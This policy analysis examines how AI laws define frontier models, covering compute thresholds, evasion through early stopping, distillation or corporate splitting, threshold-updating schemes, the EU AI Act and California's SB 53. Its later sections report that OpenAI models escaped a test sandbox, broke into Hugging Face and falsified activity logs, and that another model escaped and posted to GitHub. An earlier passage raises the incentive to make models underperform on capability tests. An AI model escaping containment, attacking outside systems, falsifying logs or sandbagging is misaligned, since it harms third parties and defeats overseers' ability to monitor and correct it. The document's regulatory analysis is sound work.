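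Suppose a regulator surveys a country's 20 largest hospital groups and finds that 12 use one developer's model for urgent work. Nine of the 12 have a tested backup, so only three seem vulnerable. But if five of the backups run on the same model, bought through a different cloud company, a fault in that model could disable eight groups at once. The regulator would discover this only by tracing each product back to its underlying model, which the hospitals might not be able to identify. So customers would have to report which products they use for essential work, and vendors would have to report which models those products contain.

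The developer of an open-weight model may not know who uses it. Customers with their own copies depend less on the developer for daily service, because they can keep using the model if the developer closes. But the copies may share a hidden flaw, and the developer cannot repair every copy itself.

Dependence would be harder to game than training compute. A provider could reduce it by helping customers prepare backups or by losing some customers to competitors, and either would make a failure less damaging. The provider might instead try to hide its role by selling through intermediaries, which is another reason to trace products back to their models.

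The criterion suits duties such as warning customers before changing a model, protecting the service against attack and helping customers switch to another provider. It would not cover a developer that kept a dangerous model for its own research, because no outside customer would depend on that model.

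## How can a definition resist evasion and stay current?

California's SB 53 imposes its heavier duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer that earns $800 million a year and wants to avoid these duties could stop a training run at 9.5 × 10^25 operations. If it already had a covered model, it could distil that model into a small one, using only 10^24 operations, and sell the small one. It could also split into two companies that each earn $400 million.

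Stopping the run early would hardly make the model safer. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, using 5 percent less compute raises loss by only about 0.25 percent.

### Six devices and three ways out

Legislators can choose among several devices against such moves, and most of them work only in some cases:

| Device | Run stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 | Distilled model | Developer split in two |
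|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cumulative compute | Covered only if training resumes | Escapes unless the parent's compute counts | Model covered, but possibly no company |
| Grouping affiliates | Escapes | Escapes | Covered if the owners are the same and the law groups compute as well as revenue |
| Measuring over a year | Covered if the year's runs together pass the line | Adds little to the yearly total | Escapes without grouping |
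| Using several indicators | Covered if one is a capability test | Covered if one is a capability test | No help with divided revenue |
| Presumption with rebuttal | Covered if the presumption starts lower | Covered if the law presumes that distilled models count | Covered only if the law presumes common control |
| Power to designate | Covered if the regulator finds out | Covered if the regulator finds out | Covered if the regulator finds out |

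Counting cumulative compute prevents a developer from evading the threshold by splitting training into stages that each fall below it. SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and modifications as well as for the initial training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If a developer stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 operations and later added 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the model's total would be 1.05 × 10^26 and the law would cover it.

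A compute threshold does not capture a distilled model unless the count includes the compute used to train its parent model. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but such a rule has to specify how much training on another model's output counts as distillation. A student who trains a small model on 10,000 answers from a commercial chatbot has, in a sense, distilled the chatbot. If the law added all of the chatbot's training compute to the count, the student's model would be classed as a frontier model. Legislators could limit the rule to models that got a minimum share of their training data from the parent, or to developers that distil their own models.

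Splitting a developer into two companies exposes another gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and hands it to the other, which adds 6 × 10^25. The total is 1.4 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model. But SB 53 places its duties on a company that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, and neither company has. California could therefore have a frontier model with no developer subject to those duties.

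Grouping affiliates only partly solves this. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's own, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. If the same owners control both companies, each counts as earning $800 million. But revenue matters only if a company is already a frontier developer, so legislators would have to group the affiliates' compute as well. Neither kind of grouping would cover two companies with different owners, even if one licensed all its training methods to the other.

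Measuring revenue over a year stops a company from arranging its figures for a single date, just as averaging stops banks from doing this with their scores. But it also delays coverage of fast-growing companies. A frontier developer that earned $200 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not be subject to California's heavier duties until January 2028.

A model's compute only accumulates, so there is nothing to average, but a law could add up all the compute a developer uses for training in a year. Three runs of 9.5 × 10^25 operations would then total 2.85 × 10^26. However, a yearly total would also capture companies that train many harmless models. A company that trained 400 video-editing models with 3 × 10^23 operations each would reach 1.2 × 10^26, unless the law counted only general-purpose models.

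Using several indicators helps only if they measure different things. *Legal Considerations* suggests that parameter count and dataset size can be useful backups for compute, even though they partly duplicate it. But a small distilled model is likely to be low on all three. A capability test is more useful if the law covers any model that passes either the compute threshold or the test. A model whose training stopped at 95 percent of the threshold should score almost the same as one that crossed it, and a good distilled model may score close to the model it was distilled from. Developers would then have a reason to make their models do badly on the test.

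A rebuttable presumption normally corrects over-inclusion, because the developer of a weak model can show that the law should not cover it. Legislators could also use one against evasion by setting it below the main threshold. A law might presume that it covers any model trained with more than 5 × 10^25 operations, unless the developer shows that the model is well behind the frontier. The developer is best placed to show this because it has the test results. It could still avoid the presumption by stopping at 4.9 × 10^25, but the model's loss would then be about 3.6 percent higher than at 10^26, compared with a quarter of one percent higher if it stopped just below that.

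In principle, a power to designate works against all three moves because, like a catch-all clause in export control, it covers cases that nobody described in advance. The European Commission has this power, but California does not. A regulator must know about a model before designating it, however, and developers below the threshold usually have no duty to notify anyone. The regulator must also defend its decision, which the Financial Stability Oversight Council failed to do in MetLife's case.

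Even a law with all six devices would miss a model that nobody outside the company knows about. It would also do little against a foreign laboratory that distilled an American model through its paid service, published the weights and did no business in the country.

### Moving the line

None of these measures keeps the threshold current. A developer that needs only 3 × 10^25 operations to train a dangerous model, because its methods are efficient, is not evading the threshold.

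| Way of updating | Who controls a change | Speed | What a company can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object | Months after the Commission decides | Little until the Commission publishes a draft |
| SB 53's annual review | The legislature and governor | Usually a year or more | The current line will probably last the year |
| Automatic index | The legislature, when it chooses the formula | Immediate | Future lines, if the rate is fixed |
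| Line tied to the leading models | In effect, whoever builds the best model | Immediate | Depends on rivals |

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts itself under powers granted by a law. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can object within three months and can extend that period to six. The Commission can also add to the benchmarks and indicators used to classify models.

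The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it brings 10^25 FLOP within reach of companies well behind the frontier.

California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them. New statutes normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, unless two-thirds of each house votes to make them effective immediately. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. If legislators adopted them in that year's session, the new definitions would normally take effect in January 2028. At the recent rate of growth, the largest training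 runs would be about five times as large by then.

Legislators had considered a faster method. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly. Amendments in 2025 replaced that power with the yearly recommendations. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the state's Government Operations Agency set new compute thresholds from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the bill's $100 million cost condition.

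Agency regulation can be slow too. A federal agency can take several months to several years to turn a proposal into a final rule, according to *Legal Considerations*, and White House review typically adds several months for economically significant rules. Agencies can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did when it waived the usual 30-day wait for part of its October 2023 chip controls. Congress can also set deadlines.

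Congress must also decide how much to delegate. An agency that can change only the number of operations in a compute threshold cannot switch to another measure when compute no longer identifies frontier models well. But if Congress lets the agency decide freely what "frontier" means, opponents can argue that Congress should have decided such an important question itself. Congress could reduce both problems by listing the measures the agency may use and explaining what they are for.

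Automatic indexing avoids the delay, but legislators have to decide what the threshold should track. Suppose it starts at 10^26 operations. If they want to cover only the most advanced models, they might raise it fivefold a year, in step with the largest training runs, and it would reach 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. If they instead want to cover every model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations today, they have to lower it as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the threshold would fall to 1.25 × 10^25 after two years, which is 1/200 of the first figure. Much of the argument over whether to raise or lower compute thresholds comes from this difference in aims.

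A fixed rate can also turn out to be wrong. Epoch AI put the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2026. If the largest runs only doubled each year, they would reach 2 × 10^27 after two years, and a threshold that had risen to 2.5 × 10^27 would cover no models. An index based on the actual size of training runs would avoid this, but it needs reliable data. Governments can index taxes to official price statistics, but outsiders' estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of three, so developers would have to report their totals to the regulator.

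A threshold tied to the leading models moves with every important release, so companies have to guess where it will be. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by setting the threshold once a year, for example at a tenth of the largest training run reported for the previous year. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 for the next 12 months. A developer planning a run for the following year would still have to guess that year's threshold.

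*Legal Considerations* describes another kind of relative definition, based on what regulators know. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a chemical is "new" if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of substances made in the United States. An AI law could similarly define frontier models as those whose abilities and risks regulators do not yet understand, and models would leave the category as regulators became familiar with them. This definition suits duties to test and disclose, but it is a poor basis for requiring safeguards, because a model that can break into company networks is just as dangerous after regulators have become familiar with similar models.

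Predictability matters most for expensive duties and bans, because a developer may commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a training run before the definition changes. If the duty is only to send a short report, a sudden change costs developers little, so a faster way of updating the definition is easier to justify. Political control is a reason to let legislators reject a change, as the EU does, but not necessarily to make them pass every change themselves. Under the 1997 supercomputer law, the six-month wait for Congress delayed changes that officials had already decided on.

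The EU and California have a different weakness in that neither requires anyone to decide whether to change the threshold. The Commission amends it only when it considers this necessary, and California's legislature can ignore the department's recommendations. A law could require a regulator to publish a decision every year, with reasons, even if the decision is to keep the threshold where it is. It could also limit each change, say to a factor of five, so that companies would know a year ahead how far the threshold could move.

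### The EU threshold in 2026

In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The threshold was still unchanged in the Act's consolidated text of July 2026 and when the Commission's power to fine model providers began in August.

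The case for raising the threshold is that, as training runs grow, a fixed threshold brings more ordinary models into a tier meant for the most advanced ones, and each provider has to argue for its own exemption. But companies had prepared for 10^25, and changing it just before enforcement began would have disrupted their plans.

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train weakened the case for a large increase in the threshold. If the Commission had raised it to 10^26, those models would no longer have been presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission would have had to show that each one met the capability test or designate it. A smaller increase, or a lower burden of proof for rebuttals, would exclude some ordinary models with less risk of excluding the advanced ones.

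### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face incident

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and faced its first serious test that summer. In July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that had not been released, had escaped an internal test and carried out the break-in. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

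SB 53 requires a report only if two conditions hold. The incident must involve one of the developer's frontier models, which brings in the compute line, and it must be a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the second condition. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, so only the fourth could apply. It has three parts:

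1. The model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It does so outside an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour.
3. The way it does so shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after Snow had given the state's view, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the findings of an investigation. They found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported. That makes it much easier to argue that the agents deceived their developer.

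Accounts differ on the second part. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the statute better, because the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself.

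The remaining requirement is a risk of catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to meet, since the break-in caused limited financial harm and was several steps removed from an event on that scale. The statute allows the state's narrower view, though one could answer that agents able to attack a website without instructions could also attack a hospital.

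It is less clear whether the compute threshold also excluded the incident. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes OpenAI as covered by the law but states that no model had yet passed 10^26 operations. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that no frontier company had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed, although Mission Local took this to mean the thresholds for reporting incidents. Neither statement settles the status of two OpenAI models from 2026. The unreleased model may not yet count as a frontier model if its training is incomplete. SB 53 covers a developer from the start of a large training run, but it defines a frontier model as one that *was trained* with more than 10^26 operations.

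The state's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not intended to make "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. On the state's reading, the law's definition of an incident excluded the break-in, whether or not the compute threshold did too. This weakens Anthropic's use of the case to argue against relying on the 10^26 threshold, because lowering the threshold alone would not have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

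Legislators deliberately narrowed the incident definition in 2025 through amendments that, according to the California Assembly, limited some of its categories to cases of actual harm. The reporting duty was meant to warn the state about emerging dangers, and a definition that requires an injury undermines that purpose.

Hugging Face first told the public about the break-in, and OpenAI then chose to reveal that its models were responsible. OpenAI also set the terms of the outside investigation. The investigators could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. A report under SB 53 might not have added much, since Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

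OpenAI still faces the attorney general's lawsuit over the incident, but a reporting duty could have alerted officials to problems before the damage occurred.

### California's review

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor the models for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That wording would cover the Hugging Face break-in without requiring proof of deception or injury. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an expert who warned that the request could also hinder competitors, who may be less able to afford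 the safeguards.

In September, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which required the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by November 16. The agency had to consider a wider incident definition that included "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as well as independent auditors inside the laboratories, outside checks of companies' safety reports, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. The order did not list the compute threshold, though the agency could add topics. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) points out that some of the measures came from SB 1047, the bill that Newsom had vetoed.

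The order's approach and OpenAI's would produce different results in some cases. According to KQED, the day before OpenAI acknowledged its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in, it reported that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. A definition based on loss of control would probably cover that incident, but OpenAI's wording would not if the model did not defeat anyone else's security.

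"Loss of control" is hard to define, and a company could argue that it had control because it eventually shut the model down. Arnold and Llerena would therefore treat loss of control and deception as sufficient but not necessary grounds for a report. They would also require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. They think a broad definition is reasonable where the report is short, and would keep narrow definitions for more burdensome duties. The state would need power to adjust the list of reportable incidents, since some will become less informative as officials learn about them.

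The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on November 18. According to the Governor of California, it recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing during training as well as before release, and state authority to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. One cause of the Hugging Face gap is that SB 53's main disclosures come when a developer releases a model. Testing during training would address that cause.

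The report's proposed baseline standards would apply regardless of a company's size, so a developer could not avoid them by stopping a training run early, distilling a model or splitting into two companies. The state would still have to define who is covered. The governor's announcement refers to "all AI companies" in one place and "all AI developers" in another. The first phrase could include a firm that puts a chatbot on its website, while the second might cover only firms that train or modify models. Independent testing at every stage would be a heavy burden for a small firm, so legislators may well bring back a threshold for that duty.

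Governor Newsom criticised thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He later signed SB 53, which has a threshold of the same size. The baseline standards would address his criticism for the first time.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 researchers on implementing SB 53, lists three choices that California has to make early: which companies the policies should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how to sort incoming information about incidents. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in these choices, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

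The three choices affect one another. SB 53 relies on companies to produce evidence about AI risks, which the state can then check and use in later laws. If the law leaves out a company, the state also loses evidence that might have shown it should have been included. A wider scope brings in more evidence but gives officials more reports to sort. If 10 companies each report two incidents a month, a small office can read all 20 reports. With 300 companies, it would receive 600 and need a way to pick out the serious ones. Ziosi et al. also describe how early rules may lock in poor policies and late ones may leave people exposed.

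Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Department of Technology's first recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due the same month, so legislators could revise the compute threshold and the incident definition in one bill. Unless two-thirds of each house votes for the bill to take effect immediately, the current definitions will probably remain in force throughout 2027.
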